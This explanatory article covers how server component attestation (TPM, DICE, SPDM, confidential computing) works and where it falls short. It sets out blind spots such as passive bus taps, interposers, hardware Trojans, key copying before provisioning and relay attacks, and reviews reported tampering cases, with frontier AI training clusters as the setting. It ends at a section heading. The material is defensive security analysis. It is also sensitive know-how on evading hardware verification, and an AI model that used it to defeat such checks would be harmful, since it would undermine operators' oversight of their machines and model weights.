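# Hardware tampering that component attestation cannot detect

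## What component attestation checks in a server

Component attestation is a protocol in which a chip signs a fresh challenge, usually together with a report of its firmware, so that a remote party can check which chip it is and what code it runs. Cloud companies want it because a server contains hardware and firmware from many suppliers, and nobody can open and inspect every machine. The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023), a specification from an industry body that shares data-center designs, gives examples of what an operator might want to know, such as whether a network adapter still holds the firmware its maker installed and whether a memory controller has received the latest security patch.

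The same questions arise at a much larger scale for the clusters that train frontier AI models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says such a cluster typically has more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, and calls for AI hardware that resists physical tampering by attackers as well resourced as states. Software can attest 100,000 GPUs every day, but no team of inspectors could check that many. However, a part needs a cryptographic key to attest, and many of the parts in a server don't have one.

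### The parts of a GPU server

A typical server for AI training has two general-purpose processors and eight GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. Memory modules plug into slots beside the processors and exchange data with them over a memory bus, a wide bundle of parallel wires. The GPUs' memory usually sits inside the GPU package, next to the computing chip. PCIe, a fast serial bus, connects the processors to the GPUs, network cards and storage drives. The GPUs exchange data with each other over separate, faster links.

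A baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the server board, allows remote control of the machine even when the main processors are off. Both the BMC and the processors load their first code from SPI flash, small memory chips that they read over a few wires, as the Open Compute Project's *OCP Security Announces Version 1.0 Specs for Root of Trust* describes. Slow management buses connect the BMC to sensors, fans and the power controllers that set each chip's voltage. The board also holds thousands of resistors, capacitors and connectors, joined by copper traces.

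| Part | Can it sign a challenge? |
|---|---|
| Main processors | Usually: current server models hold keys for attesting protected workloads |
| GPUs | Recent data-center models can |
| Network cards, storage drives | Many recent ones can |
| BMC | Some can, or have a security chip beside them that can |
| SPI flash | Ordinarily no; another chip hashes its contents |
| Memory modules | Ordinarily no; a small chip on the module stores its type and serial number, unsigned |
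| Power controllers | Ordinarily no, though many hold firmware or settings |
| Resistors, capacitors, connectors, traces | Never: they have no logic |

Even when a part has a key, attestation with that key seldom covers every component around it. The Open Compute Project's specification sets its boundaries at replaceable units, such as a PCIe card or a drive, and leaves the detailed contents of each unit out of scope. On a network card with dozens of components, only one chip signs the attestation.

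### One attestation, step by step

A chip in a network card, for example, receives or generates its keys and certificate in the factory, during a step called provisioning. In the design that the Open Compute Project prefers, the chip generates a random number, called its unique device secret, that only its own key-generation function can read. The chip derives an identity key pair from this secret, and the manufacturer's certificate authority, a guarded system, signs a certificate for the public key. The specification compares the result to a "trustworthy serial number". The chip then uses the identity key to certify a second key pair, the attestation key, which it uses for routine signing.

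Manufacturers often prefer to generate the secret on an outside machine and inject it into the chip, because this is faster. The specification allows injection but recommends against it, since an injected secret has existed outside the chip.

Years later, perhaps, the card powers up in a server. Its root of trust, the small piece of hardware and code whose correctness everything else assumes, hashes the next layer of firmware before running it. This hash is a measurement: a short number that changes unpredictably if even one bit of the firmware changes. The chip adds each measurement to a register by the rule

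new value = Hash(old value ‖ measurement)

where ‖ means joining the two end to end. If the register starts at zero and the firmware has three layers with hashes m₁, m₂ and m₃, it ends up holding H(H(H(0 ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂) ‖ m₃). Firmware can extend the register further but cannot wind it back. A malicious third layer therefore cannot erase the record of itself, because the second layer measured it before it ran.

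Now the verifier steps in. This is a program on the main processor, on the BMC or on a separate trusted machine. It fetches the card's certificate chain and sends a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted. The card replies with its measurements m and a signature which, stripped to essentials, is

s = Sign(k, n ‖ m)

where k is the private attestation key and n the nonce. The verifier checks that the certificates lead back to a root the operator already accepts, that the signature fits the public key in the last certificate and covers the nonce just sent, and that m agrees with a reference manifest of known-good values.

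Each check blocks a different attack. The nonce prevents an attacker from replaying an earlier valid response. The signature exposes counterfeit cards, which can copy a genuine card's public certificates but cannot sign the challenge without its private key. The comparison with the manifest detects altered firmware on a genuine card.

The Open Compute Project lets operators set their own policy on whether to admit, repair, isolate or disable a card that fails a check, and on whether to admit devices that cannot attest at all. Memory modules have no keys, so an operator who refused every part without a key could not use any of them.

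### TPM, DICE, SPDM and platform certificates

Four standards supply most of the machinery. They do different jobs, and one server may use all of them.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip, or an equivalent function inside another chip, that holds keys and a set of measurement registers. According to the Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium behind the standard, the TPM's maker creates an endorsement key on it and installs a signed certificate as evidence of its origin. The TPM is used mainly for the boot of the main processors. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, documentation for a widely used open-source firmware base, lists what the registers cover: register 0 the basic boot firmware, register 1 the host's configuration, registers 2 and 3 drivers and their settings, register 4 the boot manager, and register 7 the policy on which signed code may start.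 The TPM only records the hashes that the boot firmware sends to it, so the record's reliability depends on the first code to run.

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) suits smaller chips that have no room for a TPM. It derives keys from a secret and the firmware's hash, roughly K = KDF(secret, Hash(firmware)), where KDF is a function that turns its inputs into a key. Altered firmware gets a different key and never has the original's. The verifier then receives either a key without a valid certificate or a certificate containing an unfamiliar hash. Legitimate updates also change the keys, so a DICE device has to issue itself new certificates, signed with a more permanent identity key.

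The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is the common protocol for these exchanges. It defines the messages one device uses to request another's certificates, a signed answer to a challenge, or measurements. The *SPDM Specification* from DMTF, a standards association of hardware and software companies, reached version 1.4.0 in May 2025, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026) made SPDM an international standard. Products already support it, including NVIDIA's network devices, for which NVIDIA (2025) documents the certificate, challenge and measurement commands. SPDM can also set up session keys, which newer schemes for encrypting PCIe links build on. The specification leaves the details of key generation and provisioning out of scope, but notes that the protocol's security depends on identities that are hard to copy.

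A platform certificate describes the whole server rather than a single chip. It is a signed list of the server's components, and each entry can include the manufacturer, model and serial number, or a network adapter's hardware address. The certificate also ties the list to a TPM or another root of trust in that server. The server's manufacturer usually issues the first certificate, and a reseller or integrator who later changes the machine can issue a "delta" certificate that records the change. According to the Trusted Computing Group, any entity may issue a platform certificate, so the verifier has to decide whose signature to accept.

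Buyers can check a delivered server against such a list. According to the Trusted Computing Group, the US National Security Agency released software in 2018 that tests whether a machine came from the claimed manufacturer and contains the agreed components. NIST, the US standards agency, later worked with Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise on a supply-chain project that included both companies' verification tools and a server from each. The check is limited by the quality of the list's entries. A GPU's entry can be backed by a cryptographic key, but a memory module's entry is based on a few characters in an unsigned storage chip, and a substitute module can carry the same characters.

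### Trusted execution environments

Component attestation lets an operator check their own server. A customer who rents that server also has to worry about the operator. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor mode that isolates and encrypts a workload and can attest to it remotely, so the customer does not have to trust the machine's owner. Confidential computing is the commercial name for renting out hardware in this mode.

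Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. In all three, the processor encrypts the workload's data before sending it to the memory modules and decrypts it when reading it back, and the keys stay inside the processor. On request, the processor signs a report containing a measurement of the workload, and the customer releases secrets, such as the weights of an AI model, only after checking the report. Recent Nvidia data-center GPUs can also attest, and data is encrypted as it passes between the processor and the GPU.

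Encryption hides what is in memory but does not by itself guarantee freshness, meaning that a read returns the latest version written and not a replayed old copy. Intel's early SGX processors enforced freshness for a small protected region. The later server designs, which cover far more memory, do not enforce it, largely because doing so would make them slower.

*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) points out that commercial TEEs exclude physical attacks from their threat models and assume that the manufacturer is honest. It breaks this trust into six assumptions: the design is as secure as the manufacturer claims; the factory built that design; the root key did not leak during manufacture; nobody with the chip in hand can extract the key cheaply; computations do not leak secrets through side channels such as power use; and nobody can forge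 an attestation. The last assumption matters most to the customer, because anyone who holds a working attestation key can sign a report for a TEE that does not exist.

### What attestation catches

Attestation can still detect several kinds of tampering and substitution. If an intruder rewrites a network card's firmware over the network, the next measurement differs from the reference value. A counterfeit GPU without a certified key fails the first challenge. If a thief or a careless technician swaps one keyed card for another, the new identity does not match the inventory. The Trusted Computing Group claims that detecting malicious component swaps is one of the method's benefits. For most operators, these events are probably more likely than physical tampering by an intelligence service.

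The Open Compute Project extends measurement a little further. It specifies that the report should reveal an open debug port, through which someone could read or change a chip's memory. It also notes that many flash chips carry a serial number from the foundry, which a device could include in its measurements to detect a replaced chip.

Attestation can miss substituted firmware if a chip reads its firmware from external flash twice, once to hash it and once to run it. Someone who controls the wires to the flash can supply a different copy the second time. The specification therefore requires validation on every read, but deployed devices may not comply, and many controllers in a server are not measured at all.

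### Five blind spots

A signature verifies only which key made it and what data was signed, so five kinds of tampering can go undetected even when every check above passes. All five require physical access, or influence over a factory or supplier. A state attacker, meaning an intelligence service or comparable body able to spend years and very large sums on one target, could obtain either.

- Passive implants on traces. An implant is any component or circuit that someone adds to hardware without the owner's knowledge. One that only picks up the signal on a wire changes no firmware and no message, and the chips at both ends go on signing correct reports. A retroreflector, a passive radio implant, belongs here: it sends the signal out by modulating the reflection of a radio beam aimed at it from outside.

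- Added parts with no identity. The verifier questions the devices it can discover. An extra chip on a flash or management bus, or an interposer (a device between two parts, such as a memory module and its slot, that can read or alter their signals), need not answer any discovery request. The inventory still matches, because nothing on it is missing.

- Genuine chips with malicious logic. Measurements are hashes of firmware and configuration. They do not cover the transistors. A hardware Trojan, malicious logic that someone built into a chip during design or manufacture, leaves the firmware hash correct, and the chip signs with a real key under a real certificate.

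- Compromise before keys are provisioned. Until provisioning the chip has no identity to check. Someone who alters it earlier gets the alteration certified along with the chip, and someone who copies the secret during provisioning can later imitate the chip from any other device.

- Parts swapped in service. When a part fails, the vendor takes it back and sends a replacement, a process known as return merchandise authorization (RMA). The replacement arrives with its own valid key, and the operator enters it in the inventory as an approved change, so the record shows a new identity and nothing about where the part has been. A swapped power controller or memory module may leave no record at all.

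## What a valid signature can and cannot prove

The five blind spots have a common logical cause. When a verifier accepts a reply, it has checked a signature over a nonce n and a measurement m. If the signature scheme is sound, one conclusion follows with near certainty:

some holder of the private key k signed n ‖ m after the verifier chose n.

A valid signature proves that a holder of the private key signed the message m, which by itself establishes nothing about the server. The holder could be the expected chip, another chip or a program with a copy of the key, and m could be a true record of the running firmware or just a number. An operator needs further premises to trust the machine. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* does not supply them and leaves policy decisions to others.

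### The five premises

| Premise | Blind spot that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The key exists only in the genuine chip | Compromise before keys are provisioned: someone copies the secret |
| The chip's logic is as designed | Genuine chips with malicious logic |
| The measurement covers everything that affects behavior | Parts swapped in service, if the replacement holds firmware or settings that no other chip measures |
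| The chip that answered is the one in the data path | Added parts with no identity, if they pass the challenge on to a genuine chip |
| Nothing else is on the wires | Passive implants and interposers |

A valid signature does not prove that a component is genuine and unmodified. A replacement part with a valid key could contain a hardware Trojan, and an attacker can steal a key long after the chip has left the factory.

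The six assumptions that Bellemare lists for trusted execution environments all concern a single chip and its keys, so they mostly subdivide the first two rows of the table. A chip could satisfy all six and still be connected to a tapped bus. The signed reply contains no evidence for the premises, so that evidence has to come from sources such as factory audits, board inspections and knowledge of which controllers hold firmware.

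### A passive tap on the bus

When a BMC checks a network card over a management bus, it first requests the card's supported SPDM versions, capabilities and algorithms. The devices in NVIDIA's documentation use SHA-384 for hashing and a 384-bit elliptic curve for signatures. The BMC then requests digests of the card's certificate chains and, if it has no saved copy, the certificates themselves. It sends a challenge containing a nonce, and the card signs a hash of the messages exchanged so far. Finally, the BMC requests the card's measurements, sending a new nonce, and the card signs its reply.

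The signature covers the conversation, so if a device on the bus altered an earlier message, verification would fail because the BMC and the card would have hashed different conversations.

Now someone attaches a passive tap, which copies the signal on the wires and puts nothing back. Let T be the complete list of messages that the BMC sends and receives. T depends on the nonces, the card's key and certificates, and its firmware, and the tap changes none of these. For any test V that a verifier could run on the messages, it follows that

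P(V(T) = alarm | tap) = P(V(T) = alarm | no tap).

A test that caught half of all tapped machines would therefore also raise an alarm on half of the clean ones. By Bayes's rule, P(tap | T) = P(tap), so an operator who thought one server in 10,000 had a tap should think the same after a year of successful daily attestations. Longer keys would not change this, because the argument does not depend on how much computing power anyone has.

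The attestation messages are of little use to the attacker because certificates and measurements are not secret and the attestation key never crosses the bus. The other data on the same wires matters more. NVIDIA's list of supported commands includes none for setting up a session key, so attestation with those commands does not encrypt that data.

The argument is limited because it treats messages as bits. A real tap draws a little current and reflects part of the signal, so an instrument that measures the wire itself might find it. Encrypting the bus is another defense, since a tap that stays hidden then collects only ciphertext.

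### When another genuine device answers

A relay attack violates a different assumption, that the chip answering the challenge is the one in the data path. Parno (2008), in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform*, describes a user, Alice, who wants to check her own PC. Malware on the PC forwards her challenge to the attacker's computer, whose genuine TPM signs a report of clean software. The malware passes the reply back, Alice accepts it, and the malware captures whatever secrets she then types. Parno called this the cuckoo attack, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own.

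The attack works because a TPM's certificate guarantees that a key belongs to some TPM, not to a specific one. Parno wrote out the user's reasoning in predicate logic and found a contradiction in it. The weak point is the axiom

CompSaysOn(c, t) → On(t, c)

which means that if computer c claims to contain TPM t, then it does. Alice vouches that her PC is physically secure, and the PC claims to contain the attacker's TPM, so the axioms imply that she can trust both. But the same TPM sits in the attacker's machine, which is not physically secure, so the axioms also imply that she can trust neither. Parno's remedy is to replace this axiom. Alice should learn which TPM is in her PC from a trusted person or through a dedicated hardware connection, and not from the PC.

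A platform certificate ties a server to a particular TPM, so an attacker can no longer use just any genuine chip. However, the attacker could keep the listed chip running somewhere else, or leave it in place behind an interposer that passes on the challenges and tampers with other traffic. Parno objects that a third party's certificate only passes the problem to the third party, which first has to find out which TPM is in the machine.

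Distance bounding uses timing to limit how far away the answering chip can be. No signal travels faster than light, so

maximum distance = speed of light × (reply time − computing time) / 2.

Timing a response can reveal a relay only if the computing time is short and predictable. Parno reported that TPMs took half a second or more for identification, with considerable variation. Light could circle the Earth about four times while an average TPM computed one signature. Newer protocols are faster. *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication* (2023) measured about 66 milliseconds for SPDM's certificate-based start-up, but light travels almost 20,000 km in that time. Even if the computing time varied by only one millisecond, the variation could mask the delay from a relay to a chip 150 km away, and an interposer on the same board might add only nanoseconds.

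Distance-bounding protocols avoid this problem by timing a series of one-bit questions that the chip can answer almost instantly. The chip signs a record of the answers afterwards. An attacker who is too far away to answer in time has to guess, and the probability of guessing all k answers correctly is 1/2ᵏ. The SPDM commands that NVIDIA lists include no such timed exchange.

Timing also fails if the attacker has extracted a key. Parno makes this point about cutting off the PC's network connection. An attacker who physically holds the second TPM can extract its private key and load it into the malware, along with the certificate and a list of good measurements, so the malware needs no relay. Researchers have since forged GPU reports in the laboratory using interposers on memory modules.

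Channel binding ties the attestation to the connection that will carry the sensitive data. In simplified form, the chip signs

s = Sign(k, n ‖ m ‖ Hash(session))

where "session" stands for the messages that set up an encrypted connection. If only the attested code holds the session's secret, a relay can forward the encrypted traffic but cannot read it. The design has to get this condition right. Sardar (2026) used ProVerif, an automated protocol verifier, to analyze attested TLS, which adds attestation to the protocol that secures most web traffic. He reported relay attacks and proposed mitigations. Even a correct binding protects only the connection it covers. It doesn't show where the chip is, and it gives no protection to data that the chip later decrypts and sends over an unencrypted bus.

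### A root of trust that reports on itself

So far, the answering chip has worked as designed. Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), gives a classic argument for why a system's report about itself is weak evidence. His example was the C compiler, a program that translates human-readable source code into machine code. The compiler was itself written in C, so its developers needed an existing copy to build each new one.

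Thompson first shows that a compiled compiler can contain information that is no longer in its source. A programmer writes the vertical-tab character's code, 11, into the source once and compiles it. After that, the source can refer to the character by its symbol, and the number remains only in the compiled program.

He then uses this to hide a back door by altering the compiler so that, when it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a second password known to him. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice, so he adds another alteration that recognizes the compiler's own source and reinserts both changes. After compiling once, he deletes both from the source, but the compiled version puts them back into every compiler it builds from the clean source. Thompson concludes that no amount of checking source code protects a user from untrusted code. He adds that such flaws are harder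 to find at lower levels, and that a well-installed one in a processor's microcode would be "almost impossible to detect".

The same problem affects a root of trust. A correct one computes m = Hash(F) for firmware F and then runs F. A malicious one can run altered firmware F′ and still report Hash(F), because the known-good value is not secret and the verifier cannot see what is running. The rule for extending measurement registers doesn't prevent this, because the malicious code runs first and can make false entries from the start. DICE has the same weakness, since it relies on the first code to use the true hash. If that code is malicious and has access to the device secret, it can compute KDF(secret, Hash(F)) and pass the result to F′.

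Unlike a compiler, a chip does not build its successors. But engineers use software to turn a design into a physical layout, and a corrupted tool could insert the same hardware Trojan into generation after generation while the design files stayed clean. A programmer who suspects a compiler can rebuild it with an unrelated one and compare the results, but a GPU buyer has no second factory that can make a copy for comparison. An independent check therefore has to involve examining the physical chip.

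### PA-Boot and the limits of a formal proof

A formal proof can rule out flaws in the messages themselves. *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (2025) modeled the full message flow of SPDM 1.2 and attacks that combine its modes. As its title indicates, the paper broke the protocol's authentication and proved that a repair restores it.

*PA-Boot* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applies formal proof more directly to hardware tampering. It considers a machine with two processors in separate sockets. The bootstrap processor starts first, then wakes the second with a message containing the memory address where it should begin executing. Ordinary secure boot checks firmware but trusts the second processor and the channel between the two. Someone who intercepts a shipment could therefore replace the second processor with a malicious one, or add a chip on the channel to change the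 address.

In PA-Boot, each processor checks the other's certificate against a root certificate. The hash of that root certificate is stored in the processor's boot ROM, a permanent memory inside the chip. The second processor then encrypts a random nonce with the bootstrap processor's public key and sends it. The bootstrap processor sends back this nonce, a nonce of its own and the hash of a temporary public key, all encrypted for the second processor. It also attaches the temporary key. The second processor replies in the same way. Both then derive a session key and use it to encrypt their later messages.

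A substituted processor fails because it lacks the private key that matches the certificate. An added chip can replace a temporary key in transit, but it cannot change the encrypted hash to match. In both cases the boot stops. The central property covers every possible run of the protocol in the model:

success ⇔ genuine second processor and certificates ∧ no man-in-the-middle attack.

Zhang and colleagues checked the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking mathematical proofs, with 348 lemmas and theorems in about 7,100 lines. The practical tests are more limited. In an earlier version of *PA-Boot*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) simulated six attacks on an Arm system, and the protocol detected all six. They imitated a swapped processor by changing its private key, and an interposer by adding a third processor. The simulator had no bus between the processors, so they used shared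 memory instead. The protocol increased the number of instructions in a Linux boot by 4.98%, and the researchers estimated that the protocol would take about 15 milliseconds on real hardware.

The proof assumes several things that an operator would like to establish. It assumes that the makers of the chips, the boards and the complete machine are trustworthy, that nobody can extract the second processor's private key or alter the boot ROM, and that the bootstrap processor is genuine because the BMC has already checked it. The BMC must be checked too, for which Zhang and colleagues suggest measured boot, so Thompson's problem recurs one step earlier in the chain of checks.

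Zhang and colleagues defend their trust in manufacturers partly by arguing that an attacker in a factory could not easily target a specific end product. This argument is less convincing for a frontier AI cluster, because its owner may order more than 10,000 nearly identical servers. The protocol also needs every participating part to have a key. The researchers expect it could extend to network cards and integrated graphics processors, but ordinary memory modules and power controllers would not qualify.

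The proof doesn't cover purely passive observation, for the same reason as in the bus example. PA-Boot detects an attack when a message no longer matches a nonce or a hash. A tap that only copies messages causes no mismatch, so the boot succeeds as it would on a clean machine. The session key keeps an eavesdropper from reading later messages between the processors, but it doesn't reveal the eavesdropping. It also doesn't protect the memory bus. Zhang and colleagues leave snooping there out of scope, along with side channels, and cite earlier work on defenses against snooping.

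## Reported cases of tampered hardware

States tamper with hardware both at the factory and on the way to the buyer. PA-Boot's proof assumes that manufacturers are honest, but the CIA secretly owned or co-owned a maker of encryption machines for decades. The NSA has opened parcels in transit to bug the equipment inside, and Israel sold its enemies pagers containing explosives.

These cases are a poor guide to how often hardware is tampered with, because nobody knows what fraction of cases becomes public. The known cases came to light because someone leaked a document or because the devices exploded, and most successful implants probably lead to neither. None of the cases involves an AI server, so they leave open whether anyone has tampered with one.

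### Leaked NSA documents

The most detailed public account of wired implants is the NSA's *ANT Product Data* (2008), an internal catalog of spying tools. In *Catalog Advertises NSA Toolbox*, an article for the German magazine Der Spiegel, Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker (2013) compared it to a mail-order catalog for NSA staff, with prices from nothing to $250,000. Many entries are malicious firmware for servers, firewalls and hard drives, and others are devices that attach to a machine's wiring.

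| Implant | Where it sits | What it does | Status in the catalog |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAGONBED | Management bus of an HP server | Gives spyware on the server a two-way radio link | Ready for immediate delivery |
| BULLDOZER | PCI bus of a desktop computer | Helps restore spyware after someone reinstalls the operating system | Released or deployed |
| COTTONMOUTH-I | Inside a USB plug | Links an isolated network to the outside by radio and loads malicious software | Available January 2009 |
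| FIREWALK | Inside a network socket | Copies network traffic and injects new packets | Prototype available August 2008 |

A verifier would have no reason to challenge most of these devices. BULLDOZER might appear in a list of PCI devices, where an operator could notice it by comparing the list with what was ordered. WAGONBED is harder to find. It uses I²C, a slow management bus. In *IRONCHEF*, Schneier (2014) reproduced the catalog page and asked readers how they might detect the implant. An electrical engineer replied that the bus needs only two signal wires plus power and ground. A malicious chip could therefore pass for a simple four-wire component. Another reader had the same server model, but his operating system detected no I²C bus, so he could not scan it for extra devices.

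IRONCHEF, the system that uses WAGONBED, also exploits the server's boot firmware. If this involves altering the firmware, a modern server with a TPM could record the change in register 0. But the NSA installed IRONCHEF through "interdiction", which Schneier takes to mean intercepting the computer during shipping. A buyer who used the first boot as the baseline would record the altered firmware as normal, so the known-good value has to come from the manufacturer. Even if the buyer detected the change, reinstalling the software would not remove the implant. According to the catalog, if someone removes the spyware from the server, IRONCHEF is used to find out why and to reinstall it.

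The catalog's prices would not deter a state. Fifty FIREWALK units cost $537,000, or about $10,700 each. At that price, an implant in each of a frontier cluster's 10,000 servers would cost about $107 million, and an attacker who wanted a copy of a model's weights might need only a few. Installation is the bigger obstacle. A practitioner who reviews server hardware for back doors argues on the site Securing Hardware that putting malicious hardware into 10,000 systems "starts out as an HR problem". The same writer concludes from the catalog that an implant works best when it gives software access to the machine and then does nothing more. Attestation might then detect the software, but it would not help against an implant that only listens.

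The evidence for the catalog's implants consists of documents. In a blog post about possible defenses, the security company LevelBlue noted that nobody had yet produced one of the hardware bugs from an actual system. The post also describes GODSURGE, a device that plugs into a motherboard's debugging connector. The Open Compute Project wants attestation reports to reveal an open debug port, so a compliant server might expose this implant.

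Appelbaum and colleagues found nothing in the documents to suggest that the manufacturers had helped the NSA or knew of the tools. Cisco said it did not work with any government to modify its equipment. Western Digital, Juniper and Huawei said they had no knowledge of modifications, while Dell said only that it complied with the laws of the countries where it operates. The companies could all be telling the truth, because interdiction does not require the manufacturer's help.

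The best evidence that the NSA tampered with hardware in transit is an article in its internal newsletter, *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010). Its author headed the department for access and target development. Staff intercepted shipments of servers and routers, took them to a secret location, installed "beacon implants", repackaged the devices and sent them on. A beacon implant contacts its controllers to report that it is active. The article calls these operations some of the NSA hacking unit's most productive.

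One shipment was bound for Syria's state telecommunications company. After several months, a beacon in the equipment contacted the NSA, which used it to explore the network. The agency discovered that the country's mobile phone traffic ran over the same equipment and began collecting records of who called whom and from where. A buyer who monitored the equipment's traffic for the first few weeks might have seen nothing unusual.

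One of the article's two photographs shows people opening a package, and the other shows a "load station" that installs a beacon. TechRadar's *Photos reveal NSA tampered with Cisco router prior to export* reported that the carton carried Cisco's brand and that the images had appeared in Glenn Greenwald's book *No Place to Hide*. Cisco reviewed the allegations and found no information about specific products or implant techniques. Schneier's *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* recounts that Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama and that the company later shipped some equipment to decoy addresses.

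The article is strong evidence because its author was describing the agency's own work to colleagues, although newsletters tend to feature successes. The article does not specify whether the beacons were extra chips or altered firmware, so it is unclear whether attestation would have detected them.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. According to Crypto Museum, a Dutch website on the history of cryptography, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, each owned half of it from June 1970, and the CIA owned all of it from June 1994. The CIA and the BND rigged the machines to make their codes easy for the two services to break. The Daily Herald, which reprinted The Washington Post's investigation, reported that the company sold equipment to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican.

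The operation is unusually well documented. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF obtained a classified CIA history of it, and an official investigation followed. GPDel (2020), the report of the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services, criticized the Swiss service for playing down the affair. As SecurityWeek reported, the delegation found that the service had known since 1993 that foreign intelligence services were behind Crypto AG. The Swiss government learned of this only in late 2019, but the delegation still assigned it some responsibility because the company had exported "vulnerable" machines for years.

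Attestation would not have helped Crypto AG's customers. If the machines had supported it, the company would have provisioned the keys, signed the certificates and published the known-good measurements. A rigged machine would have passed every check because the rigged design was the official one. Bellemare lists as an assumption of trusted execution environments that the design is as secure as the manufacturer claims, and Crypto AG's owners deliberately violated that assumption. A customer could have discovered the weakness only by analyzing the encryption independently.

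The case also shows how long such an operation can stay secret, since fifty years passed between the purchase and the publication of the CIA's history. However, Crypto AG was a specialist supplier that two intelligence services could buy outright. A state might not be able to take over a large chipmaker in the same way, but it could put pressure on one or recruit a few of its engineers.

### The exploding pagers

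On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded at almost the same time. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people and injured thousands. In November 2024 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged that he had approved the pager operation.

The pagers carried the brand of the Taiwanese company Gold Apollo, which denied making them and said a Budapest firm had produced them under license. Reuters reported in October 2024 that the explosive was a thin sheet hidden between the cells of the battery pack. The physical evidence is therefore much stronger here than for the NSA's implants, and the state responsible has admitted its role.

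Attestation checks keys and firmware, so it would not detect an explosive in a battery pack. A pager that could sign a challenge might still have reported correct firmware until it exploded. The buyers also trusted a brand name without knowing who had built the devices. A certificate can prevent that mistake only if its issuer knows who built them.

The attackers needed the pagers to work normally for a few months and then did not mind revealing themselves, whereas a spy who wants to keep copying data from an AI cluster has to stay hidden for as long as its servers are in use.

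### Radios in Chinese-made inverters

In May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. An inverter converts current from solar panels into the form the electricity grid uses. The concern was that someone could use the radios to bypass a utility's firewall and switch off or damage equipment remotely.

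Reuters relied on unnamed sources, who did not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices they had found. China's embassy in Washington objected to what it called a smear of the country's infrastructure achievements. Without a model number, outside researchers could not buy the same inverter and inspect it.

An undocumented radio isn't necessarily malicious. Manufacturers service inverters remotely, and one might install the same communications board in every model but document it for only a few. Similarly, Securing Hardware notes that inexperienced observers mistake ordinary engineering solutions in servers for implants, and that some unexplained parts exist to prevent counterfeiting or to get around such protection. To establish malice, investigators would need to examine what the radio can control and whom it contacts.

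If the report is accurate, the radios are added parts with no identity, so attestation of the inverter's main controller would not reveal them. A full list of the parts that belong on the board would be more useful, but only if someone opened the inverter and checked the board against the list.

### The Supermicro dispute

The best-known claim about server implants is disputed. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had arranged for factories to add a tiny chip to motherboards made for Supermicro, a US server company. Its unnamed sources said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the claims. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took a similar position. In December 2018 Supermicro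 said that an outside firm had tested a sample of its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg published a broader report in February 2021, again based largely on unnamed sources, which Supermicro also rejected.

Bloomberg published pictures of the part but no specimen. *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, a post by A. Theodore Markettos on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge University's security researchers, examined the pictures. The part measures roughly 1 by 2 millimeters and has six pins, enough for an SPI flash chip's four signal wires and two power connections. Bloomberg's animation placed it on a Supermicro board between the BMC and the SPI flash, in a spare position for another flash chip. Markettos called this location "just the right place" to compromise the BMC.

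A part this small could probably alter only a little of the data passing between the two chips, but that might be enough. If the BMC's boot software allowed loading over a network, which Markettos considered a big "if", a small change could make it fetch the rest of the malicious code from elsewhere. He also found no sign that this BMC required signed firmware. A compromised BMC could potentially read and write much of the server's main memory over PCIe.

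Markettos judged the story technically plausible but noted that it contained "few facts, and much supposition". The attackers would have needed to alter the board's design, reprogram the assembly process and make a custom package for the chip. One reader of the post asked why anyone would build an implant when a factory could install malicious firmware. One reply was that a buyer's first update could erase the firmware but not the implant. Another reader, who administered computing clusters, wrote that well-run data centers give the BMC network no route to the internet. In that case, the BMC in Markettos' scenario would need another way out, perhaps through the main network card.

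Securing Hardware also considered the attack feasible but concluded that the pictures were mock-ups, because the component shown resembled a radio part from a mobile phone and would look out of place on a server board. Modified BMC firmware could have provided most of the same capabilities at much lower cost. The writer was still confident that there was "some truth to the story", but had no inside information and acknowledged earning money from interest in hardware security.

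Attestation on a current server might catch an implant like this if the BMC runs the same copy of the firmware that its root of trust hashed. It could miss the implant if the BMC reads the flash once to hash the firmware and again to run it, or if a separate security chip checks the flash over a different path.

The missing specimen is evidence too, but its weight depends on the size of the alleged operation. Suppose attackers modified N boards, and each had an independent chance q of reaching someone who found and published the implant. Then

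P(no published specimen) = (1 − q)ᴺ.

If each tampered board has a 0.5% chance of being discovered, the probability that none is discovered is about 95% for 10 boards and below 1% for 1,000. The chance of discovery should also rise as companies retire old servers and sell them second-hand, which the cluster administrator expected within about five years. The lack of a specimen eight years after the first report seriously weakens the claim that implants reached almost 30 companies, but it gives little reason to rule out an operation against a handful of machines.

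## Laboratory implants on management controllers and flash buses

Nobody has produced the chip that Bloomberg described, but researchers have built several implants of the same general kind. Their experiments show how much a small device can do with one or two wires on a circuit board and how often it fails, but they cannot show whether anyone attacked Supermicro's customers.

### Why the BMC is the usual target

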